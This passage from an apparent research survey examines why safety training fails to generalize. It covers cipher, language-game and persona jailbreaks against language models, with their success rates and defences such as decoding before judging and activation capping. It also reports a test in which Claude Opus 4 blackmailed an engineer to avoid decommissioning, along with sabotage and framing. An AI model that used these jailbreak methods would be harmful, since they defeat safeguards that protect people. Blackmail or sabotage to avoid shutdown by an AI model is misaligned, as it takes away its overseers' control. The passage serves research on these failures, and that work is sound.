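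Other models learned the cipher only from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers 2.3% of the time in plain text and 43.0% in cipher, while its benchmark scores changed by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12.0%, although its MMLU score fell by more than 7.3 points. In a further comparison, GPT-5.3 Instant complied with only 1% of harmful requests in cipher. It refused 26% in cipher and 70% in plain English. Those refusals alone don't show whether the content of the requests or the use of a cipher triggered them.

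The result also holds for other ciphers. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers rose by 69 and 56 points under two more elaborate substitution schemes, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 1.0% to 23.3% under a rule that reverses the text.

Li and colleagues also corrupted the cipher with random errors. As they deleted more characters, Llama 3's benchmark scores and its rate of harmful answers both fell to about zero, which supports the view that the model was reading the requests. With 40% insertions instead, the model got almost no benchmark questions right but still gave harmful answers to 36% of the harmful requests. The scoring may partly explain this difference. A benchmark answer counted only if the fine-tuned model first recovered the question's original wording, while a harmful answer counted without that step. A model that caught only the gist would therefore fail the benchmark but might still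 give harmful help. Another possible reason is that AdvBench requests are repetitive and the training data included harmful examples from the same set.

Other trained behaviour weakened in cipher too. Gemini 3 Flash sided with the user's opinion over the reference answer in 52.0% of cases in plain text and 68.7% in cipher, while GPT-4.1 mini did so in 56.0% and 70.3%. On questions that give no basis for choosing between two people, Gemini 3 Flash picked the stereotyped answer 2.0% of the time in plain text and 15.7% in cipher, while GPT-4.1 mini picked it 7.3% and 28.7% of the time. A model that reads cipher less accurately might also guess more often, and some guesses will match the stereotype. Counting how often the models chose the person who goes against the stereotype would help separate bias from guessing.

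### What learning the cipher may have taught

The adaptation itself may have weakened refusal, since a tenth of the examples showed harmful answers. Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 by varying the share of harmful examples.

| Harmful share of training data (%) | Harmful answers, plain (%) | Harmful answers, cipher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 40.3 |
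| 5 | 2.0 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 79.7 |

After fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, the model gave harmful answers to 40.3% of ciphered requests but only 1.7% of plain ones, so fine-tuning had not destroyed its general ability to refuse. Including harmful examples made the problem much worse.

GPT-4.1 mini's fine-tuning always included harmful examples, so it is unclear how much of its 61-point rise depends on them. Its rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from zero to 13.3%, so fine-tuning had weakened its refusals in plain English too. The prompts for Gemini and Claude also contained harmful examples, and Li and colleagues accept that this setup can't fully separate the effect of the cipher from that of those examples. But they report similar trends when the prompt contains only harmless examples.

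Every ciphered example in the harmless-only training data ended in a helpful answer, so the cipher perfectly predicted compliance. Xiao and colleagues found the same problem with lists and poems. The harmless-only result may therefore reflect the new training as much as gaps in the old safety training. The low compliance rate on plain requests doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model that had learned to comply with anything in cipher would also refuse plain requests.

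One Llama 3 run gives another reason for caution. After harmless-only training, the model complied with 41% of ciphered harmful requests and refused 10%. Its answers to the other 49% were unclear, neither helping nor refusing. The decoded text was well formed, so the model could write in the cipher. Its benchmark scores show that it could also read exam questions, but they don't guarantee that it fully understood every harmful request.

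The main advantage of Base64 as a test is that models can already read it, so the experiment doesn't have to train them to. The Base64 evidence suggests that encoding the request alone had fairly little effect in 2023. The strongest results for mismatched generalization therefore come from experiments that also changed the form of the answer, the training data or the examples in the prompt.

### Defences against language games

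A language game, such as Pig Latin, changes words by a rule that people can learn to speak. The result is easier to read than a cipher, and a slight change to the rule makes a new game. To test how far a defence generalizes, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, built families of custom games whose rules differ by small steps. They found that, in both open and closed models, safety fine-tuning on one game failed to protect against even minimal variations of it.

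That is only a slight shift from the style used in training. A model that had learned to work out the request and then judge it should have handled the change of rule, as long as it could still read the text. The failure is consistent with a model that learned to refuse based on the features of one particular game. It also agrees with the formatting results, where safety examples protected best against requests in the same format.

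The defence could also have taught the model to refuse everything in the trained game, as training on past-tense refusals may have taught GPT-3.5 to refuse questions about the past. A high refusal rate in the trained game would then be weak evidence that the model recognised harm there, and it would be unsurprising if the refusals disappeared in a variant. Testing the model on harmless requests in both games would reveal this. Long and colleagues also used an automated system to discover and refine games that work as jailbreaks. When such a system searches for weaknesses, it should make as many attempts in the trained game as in the variants, for the same reason that Xu's search had to run in standard Mandarin as well as in dialect.

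### Decoding first, then judging

A model that can decode a harmful request and can refuse the same request in plain English has both abilities it needs to refuse the encoded version, but it may lack a step that connects them. Li and colleagues tested this by having models write out each ciphered request in plain English before answering. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave harmful answers after training on only harmless examples.

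| | AdvBench, plain / cipher (%) | HarmBench, plain / cipher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main procedure | 1.7 / 40.3 | 4.7 / 46.0 |
| No decoding step for any prompt | 2.0 / 41.3 | 5.7 / 44.7 |
| Decoding step for every prompt | 2.3 / 14.3 | 5.0 / 21.7 |

In the main procedure, the model decoded benchmark questions but not harmful requests, which could have exaggerated the asymmetry. Omitting the decoding step for both made little difference to harmful answers. Including it for both closed 69% of the gap between plain and ciphered requests on AdvBench and 60% on HarmBench. Benchmark scores barely changed, so the improvement in safety didn't come from the model understanding less.

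Much of the refusal came back once the request appeared in plain English, so the cipher probably hadn't simply switched refusal off. But this doesn't show that the model understands harm. A model that refuses when it sees hazard words would improve in the same way, because decoding restores those words. Decoding turns an unfamiliar style into a familiar one, which allows any safeguard that works in the familiar style to act.

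Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, can take this step unprompted. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes training the o-series models to use such reasoning for safety. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful without safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety policies, collected reasoning and answers that referred to them, removed the policies from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting examples, so the model had to learn the policies well enough to recall them. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward answers that a second model, which could see the policies, rated highly.

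OpenAI's published example is a request in ROT13 for help with avoiding the police. The o1 model decodes the text in its reasoning, compares the request with the policies, and refuses. GPT-4 had given mostly unclear answers in ROT13 the year before. As predicted, later models learned to read it, but in this example the ability helped the safeguard work. The model's reasoning also includes a remark that the user is presumably using the code to get around the policy, so the refusal may be partly a response to the code as well as to the content.

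One chosen example can't establish how often this happens. OpenAI says more broadly that the training generalizes strongly to safety situations unlike those in the training data. It reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o both at resisting the jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT benchmark and at answering XSTest's harmless prompts. A model that had merely learned to refuse more often should have done worse on the harmless prompts. But XSTest is in plain English, so it can't show whether o1 tends to refuse encoded prompts.

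The most direct way to test whether reasoning lets a model apply its safety training to unfamiliar styles is to train it on safety examples in plain English only, then test it on encoded and translated requests. Comparing it with a second model, trained on encoded and translated examples as well, would show how much the missing examples matter. If the first model refused harmful requests nearly as often as the second and still answered harmless encoded requests, its judgement would have carried over to styles its safety training never covered.

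Other results suggest that reasoning helps unevenly. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that o1 was safer than earlier models overall but remained vulnerable to prompts that encode a request as mathematics. These prompts also give the model a problem to solve, so competing objectives may contribute to the vulnerability. They may also have no single plain-English original to recover, which would make decoding less useful than it is for a cipher.

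Li and colleagues also ran Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet with their default reasoning settings. In one run, Gemini complied with 50% of the ciphered requests and refused 42%, while Claude complied with 14% and refused 85%. Being able to reason was evidently not enough to make Gemini refuse most of the requests, though the harmful examples in its prompt may have pushed it towards complying. How a developer trains a model to use its reasoning probably matters more than whether the model reasons.

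*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* takes that approach, training models to reason about each request from several safety perspectives. It reports significantly better generalization to unfamiliar attacks than refusal training alone. An earlier version, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, explains why this might help. When the researchers drew several answers from a refusal-trained model and kept the best, its safety on unfamiliar attacks improved as the number of answers grew. They infer that the model has enough knowledge about safety but doesn't reliably use it.

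The inference needs care because repeated sampling can make a safeguard look more effective than it is, just as it can with a jailbreak. A model that refused at random 20% of the time would have an 83% chance of refusing at least once in eight answers.

A stronger sign of knowledge is that most of a model's answers to a request are safe. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, looked for this in small models trained on the safety reasoning of stronger ones. They sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt in three jailbreak benchmarks. For a significant fraction of the prompts where a model's single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

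Unsafe answers also had internal activations closer to those of the original model, before it learned to reason about safety. Choosing the answer least like the original model cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark, though scores on GSM8K and MMLU fell by 8% and 11%. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that a model can learn the patterns of safety reasoning and still keep unsafe behaviour from the original model. The result suggests that a model might decode a request, reason about it and still sometimes comply, though their benchmarks didn't single out encodings.

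The tests of o1 may also have been easier than future ones. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people had essentially designed the jailbreaks in those tests for models without this kind of training. A cipher works best against a safeguard that never sees the decoded text. If a model decodes the request first, an attacker has more reason to change the request's apparent purpose, which changes its content as well as its style.

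## Personas and role-play

Persona prompts tend to combine a character's voice with a claim about who the user or the model is, a fictional frame, and an instruction to ignore rules. They look like just changes of style because the voice is usually distinctive.

Suppose a library runs a chatbot whose one rule is not to give away the endings of novels. A reader who wants to know how a detective story ends builds a persona prompt in four steps.

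| Part | What the reader adds | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of speaking | Pirate slang in the question | Surface style |
| Claim of identity | A statement that the chatbot is a pirate captain, or that the reader is the book's editor | Who seems to be answering or asking, and so the likely purpose |
| Fictional frame | A scene in which the captain tells the crew the story | The kind of answer, which is now a piece of fiction |
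| Instruction about rules | A statement that captains ignore library rules | The instructions that the chatbot has to reconcile |

Only the slang leaves the content unchanged. An editor may have a good reason to ask about the ending, and writing a scene aboard a ship is a different task from writing a plot summary. If the chatbot gives away the ending after the fourth step, the slang may have played no part in that.

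### Persona jailbreaks

Users soon shared role-play jailbreaks for ChatGPT online, and Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected and studied such prompts in 2023. That year, Rusheb Shah and colleagues automated the writing of persona prompts, choosing characters likely to comply with a given kind of harmful request.

Persona prompts still draw harmful answers from some newer models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,100 combinations of persona and question from Shah's dataset and tested them on Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the models received only the question.

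Some of that gap comes from content. One question in the dataset is how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment, which a model can answer by suggesting a boycott. The persona is an extremist who promotes violence, so it adds a harmful purpose that the question lacks. A low rate of harmful answers to the questions without the persona therefore doesn't show that the models were refusing them.

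In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) put harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, in their original wording, inside four role-play prompts with professional settings. They divided each prompt into an assigned role, a scenario, and a closing set of task instructions and rules, and tested all eight combinations of these parts. The table averages the results for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

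| Parts around the request | Harmful help (%) | Refusal (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 78.0 | 8.1 |
| Role | 17.7 | 73.3 | 9.0 |
| Scenario | 19.3 | 64.0 | 16.7 |
| Task and rules | 26.4 | 64.6 | 9.0 |
| Role and scenario | 50.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Role, task and rules | 50.9 | 40.3 | 8.8 |
| Scenario, task and rules | 65.8 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 80.2 | 4.4 | 15.4 |

Assigning a role had little effect by itself. Added singly, the three parts raised harmful help by 3.8, 5.4 and 12.5 percentage points, which sum to 21.7. Using the role, the scenario, and the task and rules together raised it by 66.3 points. The scenario, task and rules produced 78% of that rise without a role. The role had a larger effect when combined with other parts, adding 31 points when used with the scenario and 24 when used with the task and rules. This may be because a role and a scenario together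 describe someone with a professional purpose better than either does alone.

The experiment doesn't isolate all four parts of a persona prompt. Its last component mixes rules with a task and an output format, and none of the components gives the model or the user an unusual voice. Judge models produced most of the labels, and humans didn't audit a representative sample of them.

Another result suggests that the surrounding text added harmful content of its own, and so changed more than the style of the request. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on the same topic. When Llama received the harmless versions with one prompt's scenario, task and rules, the judge still found harmful help in 31.4% of the answers and useful, safe help in only 14.3%. That prompt concerned simulated attacks, so the model could describe an attack that the user's request had not mentioned.

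### Claims of identity alone

Some evidence suggests that a short description of a role now seldom changes whether a model refuses. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B system prompts that described the user in one sentence, for example as a helper at a children's homework club. These descriptions very rarely turned an answer into a refusal. A jailbreak has to turn a refusal into an answer, but Guo and colleagues also observe that alignment training tends to make a model refuse almost every adversarial prompt, whatever the role.

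The result doesn't extend to full role-play prompts. Qwen3 14B, a larger model from the same family, refused 99.4% of AdvBench requests and 69.8% of HarmBench requests when Chowdhury and colleagues sent them plainly, but it refused none inside any of the four role-play prompts. The plain requests came with a short system message that the others lacked, which may have contributed to the difference. Both findings fit the table above, in which a role alone had little effect and the complete prompt had a large one. All of these are open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the rates may be very different for the leading closed models.

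A claim of identity can also raise refusal. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured how sociodemographic personas affect refusals of harmless requests, using a logistic regression that also included the model, the task and the phrasing. The coefficient was 2.62 for a "Black" persona, 2.18 for a "White" one and 0.06 for "man". With the other factors equal, the odds of refusal were therefore

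exp(2.62 − 0.06) ≈ 13

times as high for "Black" as for "man". The high figure for "White" suggests that mentioning race made models cautious, much as stated race did in Haq and Saldías's study. Paraphrasing the prompt had a weaker effect, and the choice of model mattered most.

Other personas make models more willing to take part in a sensitive task. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on language models and found that giving a model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals to divide rewards between social groups. The paper notes that both personas described character traits, so a persona consisting only of a name would be needed to test whether any identity is enough to reduce refusals.

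### The Assistant as one character among many

Persona prompts may bypass refusals by creating competing objectives, or because refusal is a habit of one character, the Assistant. The second explanation draws on the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

This would explain why the context of a training example matters. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, but the effect largely disappears if the training prompts ask for insecure code. On this account, unrequested flaws suggest a malicious character, while writing insecure code on request suggests an obliging one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect, in which assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories about people took on traits of the characters they resembled, although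 the stories did not describe the assistant.

The account is hard to refute, however. Some meaningless strings of text also make models comply with harmful requests, and they don't seem to suggest any particular persona. Marks and colleagues propose that such strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant without replacing it. That may be right, but then a failure with no visible change of persona doesn't count against the account.

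Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, give researchers a way to measure character inside a model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, the procedure starts from a description of a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers collect the model's activations when prompts encourage the trait and when prompts discourage it, then subtract one average from the other:

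v = mean(h | trait encouraged) − mean(h | trait discouraged)

Here h is the vector of activations at one layer. Adding a positive multiple of v to h as the model runs strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. System prompts, examples and fine-tuning data also shift activations along these vectors. Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that training and prompting both select from characters the model already represents.

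Zhong and Li used this procedure on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with eight instructions for each trait, eight against it, and 15 questions. They extracted the vectors for opposing traits, such as hostile and patient, separately. The opposing vectors had roughly mirror-image effects on ratings of hostility and emotional attunement, so Zhong and Li conclude that the vectors capture dispositions rather than surface style. These ratings don't establish that, because a judge can recognise both qualities largely from tone. A better test would be whether the hostile vector changes the model's decisions when its answers have a fixed, neutral wording.

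### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in activation space that represents the Assistant. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and asked each of three models 240 questions in every role. A judge model removed answers that did not express the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers in the model's default character.

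The role vectors varied along only a few main dimensions. The strongest ran from fantastical characters to ones like reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant lay near the consultants' end. The correlation between how any two models arranged the roles on this dimension was above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis at each layer as

v = mean(h | default Assistant) − mean of the role vectors

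Much of the axis seems to exist before alignment fine-tuning. Adding it to the activations of two base models made them describe more helpful and professional people, such as therapists and consultants. Adding it to the tuned models made persona jailbreaks less successful, mostly because the models gave harmless answers. Refusals rose only slightly, so a study that counted only refusals would have missed most of the improvement.

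Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. The researchers had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the tested models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. Requests for a particular authorial voice were among the messages associated with drift, so a manner of speaking may suggest a different character. That could help explain why asking for Shakespearean English raised attack success rates so much in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, although these didn't measure the axis.

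Distance from the Assistant persona only moderately predicts harmful answers. In another test, a model played a role in its first answer and then received a harmful question. The first answer's position relative to the Assistant correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers. Moving away from the Assistant persona seems to make harmful answers possible, and the new character's traits seem to affect whether the model gives them.

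To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues used activation capping. If the activations at a chosen layer fall below a threshold τ on the axis, the method moves them back up to it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The term ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis, assuming v has length 1. When that position is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play and default answers, which was close to the Assistant's average position. They capped eight layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

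Capping cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using the same measures, so the result probably overstates the benefit somewhat. The four tests don't measure whether capping makes a model refuse borderline but harmless requests.

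Even so, the experiment supports the idea that persona jailbreaks work partly by moving a model away from the Assistant. It also suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because a 60% cut from the lowest original rate, 65.3%, would leave about 26%, far above the rates for the bare questions.

### Character or competing instructions

The two explanations overlap because a prompt that introduces a character also tells the model to play it. Their predictions differ when researchers separate the character's introduction from the instruction to play it.

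| Test | If refusal depends on the Assistant character | If competing instructions cause compliance |
|---|---|---|
| A character's voice, with no stated role or instructions | Refusal weakens if the voice moves the model away from the Assistant | Refusal holds |
| An instruction to comply, with no character | Refusal holds while the model stays near the Assistant | Refusal weakens |
| A full persona prompt, with movement along the axis capped | Refusal or another safe answer returns | Compliance continues |

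Chowdhury and colleagues found that models often complied without an assigned role, which favours the competing-instructions explanation on the second test. But a scenario can suggest a character without naming one, and they didn't measure where their prompts moved the models on the assistant axis. On the third test, capping gave an intermediate result. Applying it to jailbreaks with no role or scenario, only an instruction, would show whether it helps only when a character is involved.

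Measurements by Zhong and Li add to the doubt about whether their compliant persona was really a character. The cosine between the compliant persona and the assistant axis was +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen, on a scale where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are unrelated. Strengthening the persona therefore did not push the models far from the Assistant.

"Persona" directions also differ between studies. Zhong and Li's had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which derived its persona direction from role-play jailbreaks, found values of +0.58 to +0.82 in two models of the same general design. Strengthening refusal and suppressing that persona direction together reduced the success rate of such jailbreaks on Mistral 7B from 86% to 51%.

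One conversation in the study by Lu and colleagues seems to support the character account. A prompt told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information, and the model gave unethical help. After the user asked several ordinary questions that called for explanations, the model moved back towards the Assistant and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. The original instruction was still in the conversation, but models pay less attention to early instructions as a conversation grows, so it may have had less effect by then. Repeating the instruction just before the harmful request would help distinguish the two explanations.

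*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) gives an example of a role overriding an instruction on a harmless task. A model asked for a search pattern in a strict format gave only the pattern when it had no persona, but broke the format by adding an introduction, explanations and examples when it had an analyst persona. An analyst's habits explain this more naturally than a conflict between stated instructions, although it is a single example.

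The most direct test of surface style would vary only a prompt's voice. Researchers could write the same harmful and harmless requests in the voice of a reckless character and of a scrupulous one, without naming either character or telling the model how to answer. If both voices were equally unfamiliar to the model but only the reckless one weakened refusal, unfamiliar wording could not explain the difference. The model might be adopting the character, or it might be treating the voice as evidence of the user's intent. Measuring the model's position on the assistant axis would help distinguish the two.

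## Tuning that carries across style but not content

A tuned behaviour can also fail in the opposite way: it may carry over to new languages and formats but not to new situations. Suppose a developer trains a model, in English, not to tell people about surprise parties. The model might keep the parties secret even when writing in Spanish or in verse, but still tell someone about a surprise gift.

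To demonstrate this pattern, a study must show that the same model keeps a tuned behaviour when familiar content appears in a new style but loses it when new content appears in a familiar style. Researchers have found something close to each result, but for different behaviours in different models.

### English training and toxicity in other languages

The best evidence that tuning can carry across languages comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). They measured toxicity rather than refusal, defining it as abusive or obscene language in a model's output. They used DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, to make the non-toxic one more probable. They used no training data in other languages and no preference data on other subjects.

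They then tested six models in 17 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They used RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. Some are professional translations from English, and others target abuse specific to one culture. Each model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each prompt, and an automatic classifier, the Perspective API, scored them. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages. It also shows perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text and rises as writing becomes less fluent.

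| Model | Toxic at least once, before / after (%) | Perplexity, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 / 3.9 | 18.7 / 23.7 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 / 6.3 | 18.6 / 25.4 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 / 14.5 | 19.1 / 21.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 / 21.4 | 14.3 / 17.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 / 20.1 | 16.3 / 19.9 |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 / 23.2 | 15.8 / 18.3 |

Toxicity fell by more than half in every model, including the two Llama models, whose pretraining data was mostly English. It fell most in the two smallest models. Li, Yong and Bach think this is because they trained all the weights of the small models but under 2% of the weights of the large ones. The small models also lost the most fluency, and a higher learning rate generally reduced toxicity further but made the text worse. The small models may therefore simply have received a stronger version of the same training.

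The drop in toxicity is unlikely to have come from the models getting worse at writing in other languages, at least for BLOOM 7.1B. Its scores on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese changed by less than one percentage point.

### Why the effect crossed languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked for an explanation inside mGPT. Each layer of a transformer contains a component called a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), whose output is a weighted sum:

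MLP(x) = Σ σ(kⱼ · x) vⱼ

Here x is the model's internal representation of the text so far. Each key vector kⱼ detects a pattern in x, and the function σ turns the strength of the match into an activation. The neuron then adds the value vector vⱼ to the representation, which makes some next words more probable.

The researchers trained a simple toxicity classifier on English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to it. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of the value vectors promoted words with related meanings in several languages at once, and prompts in many languages activated the matching keys. When the researchers directly lowered the 36 activations, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on the classifier's scale. DPO also lowered these activations in every language, so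 the English data apparently affected neurons that the languages share.

If that is right, the effect should be strongest in languages that the model represents similarly to English. To test this, the researchers took 200 toxic prompts in each language and checked how often the English sentence with the closest internal representation was the correct translation. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so it accounts for about half of the variation between languages. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

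This is a real style shift, but what the model learned may be shallow. A model that stops producing obscenities and insults in 17 languages has learned something close to a multilingual list of words to avoid. It might still write a polite defence of cruelty, which a toxicity classifier could easily miss. All the tests also used the same task, continuing text that invites abuse, so they don't show whether the training would affect other tasks.

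The result is compatible with the finding that GPT-4's refusals broke down in Zulu. The classifier supports only high- and mid-resource languages, so the study could not include the languages in which refusal was weakest. The behaviours also differ, because a model can avoid toxic text just by making certain words less likely, but to refuse a request it has to work out what the user wants and then decline to provide it.

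Most of the newer models that Lee and colleagues tested refuse about as reliably in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This could be the same kind of transfer on a larger scale, or the models may have been trained on refusals in low-resource languages such as Swahili. Developers rarely publish which languages their safety data includes, so it is usually hard to tell which explanation is right.

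### Training against a test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of failures on new content. It concerns agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own with tools does something harmful to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In the best-known test, a model reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to decommission it, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96% of trials.

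The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of "honeypots", situations in which an AI has a strong goal and a tempting, unethical way to achieve it. They collected answers in which the model resisted and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of them. In another version, they added instructions to think about its values when the model wrote the training answers, then removed those instructions before training. These answers explained why the model was declining, while the ordinary ones often just ignored the temptation.

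They also built a very different dataset of ordinary chats in which a user asked Claude for advice and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model only had to give a thoughtful answer in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

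| Training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Misaligned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22 |
| Honeypots, model resists | 30 | 15 |
| Honeypots, model resists and explains its values | about 30 | 3 |
| The same, larger set | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the large honeypot set, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. More importantly, honeypot training did not improve the model's results in an automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice did best.

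Anthropic's released models fit this picture. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The two models also differ in many other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on honeypots too, and Anthropic reports that it was the first in an unbroken run of Claude models with a perfect score on the blackmail test, so we can't tell from a perfect score whether a model has learned the broad lesson or the narrow one.

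### Whether the training shared a format with the test

The honeypot training doesn't test whether good behaviour transfers across style. The training scenarios were structured like the test, with a goal set in advance and an opportunity placed in the model's way. The audit covered other situations and presented many of them differently. Format and content therefore changed together, and the model's good behaviour may depend on the kind of dilemma, the way the scenario was laid out, or both.

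The advice data provides a partial control. It worked even though it looks nothing like the tests, since it contains no autonomous action and the user has the dilemma. Transfer clearly does not require a shared format, but a shared format may still have limited the honeypot training, much as format limited the benefit of safety examples in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

It is also unclear how new the advice data's content was. Both datasets involve breaking a norm to reach a reasonable goal, and at that level of description the move from advice to action is a change of format. It is a change of content if advising someone else is a different task from resisting temptation. The second description seems better, because people and models can both give good advice that they don't follow, but the line between the same content and new content is not sharp here.

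The datasets also differ in the quality of their answers. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than the original 22%, so distance from the test evidently did not make the advice data effective. A fairer comparison would present the same dilemmas both as autonomous tasks and as requests for advice, with the same reasoning in the answers and the same number of tokens.

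Two other experiments hold more of the content fixed. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues took harmful requests from this kind of chat-based reinforcement learning, left the user's message unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that were of no use for the request. The model improved on the honeypot tests somewhat faster than with plain chats alone. The gain was small but significant, which suggests that part of the original problem was that what the model learned was tied to the chat format. Nawal and colleagues likewise found that refusal learned in chat carried over to tool calls in only some models.

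Some of the system prompts complicate this by describing circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might be acceptable. That changes the apparent purpose of the request, and so its content. Adding only the tool descriptions would isolate the effect of format.

The other experiment varied the format of the training text. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about Claude's constitution, then converted each one into a chat in which a user asks a question and the assistant gives the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution more accurately and invented less than models trained on the chats, though the advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat could also teach a model that the assistant tends to make things up about this subject.

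Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved much more often in the research sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", even though the situation was otherwise the same. The name isn't purely a matter of style, since it identifies the character the model is playing, and the result fits the view that safe behaviour belongs partly to the Assistant character. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that failures on these tests come from content alone.

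### Documents, stories and character

The constitution documents and a set of fictional stories were even further from the tests than the advice. The stories portrayed AIs acting in line with the constitution and did not target blackmail or similar temptations. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's reasons and state of mind. In the best version, training a base model on a large set of documents and stories before general chat training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

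Neither the style nor the situations matched the test, so this is good evidence that a tuned behaviour can persist across both kinds of shift at once. The transfer was incomplete, since blackmail still occurred in about a fifth of trials. It is also unclear what caused the transfer. Kutasov and colleagues wrote many of the stories to model psychological health, but they accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

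In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, before alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could generalize to different values if they had first been trained on documents about different specifications. Fine-tuning examples are usually compatible with several lessons, and what a model has already learned helps determine which one it learns from them.

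Anthropic's later experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement dates from December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and comes from the company that developed those methods. But it is a general judgement, not an experimental result, and the contexts could be narrow in format or in content. A model that is candid in chat but not when writing code might be responding to the change in format or the change in subject matter.

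### Evidence that lessons cross kinds of harm

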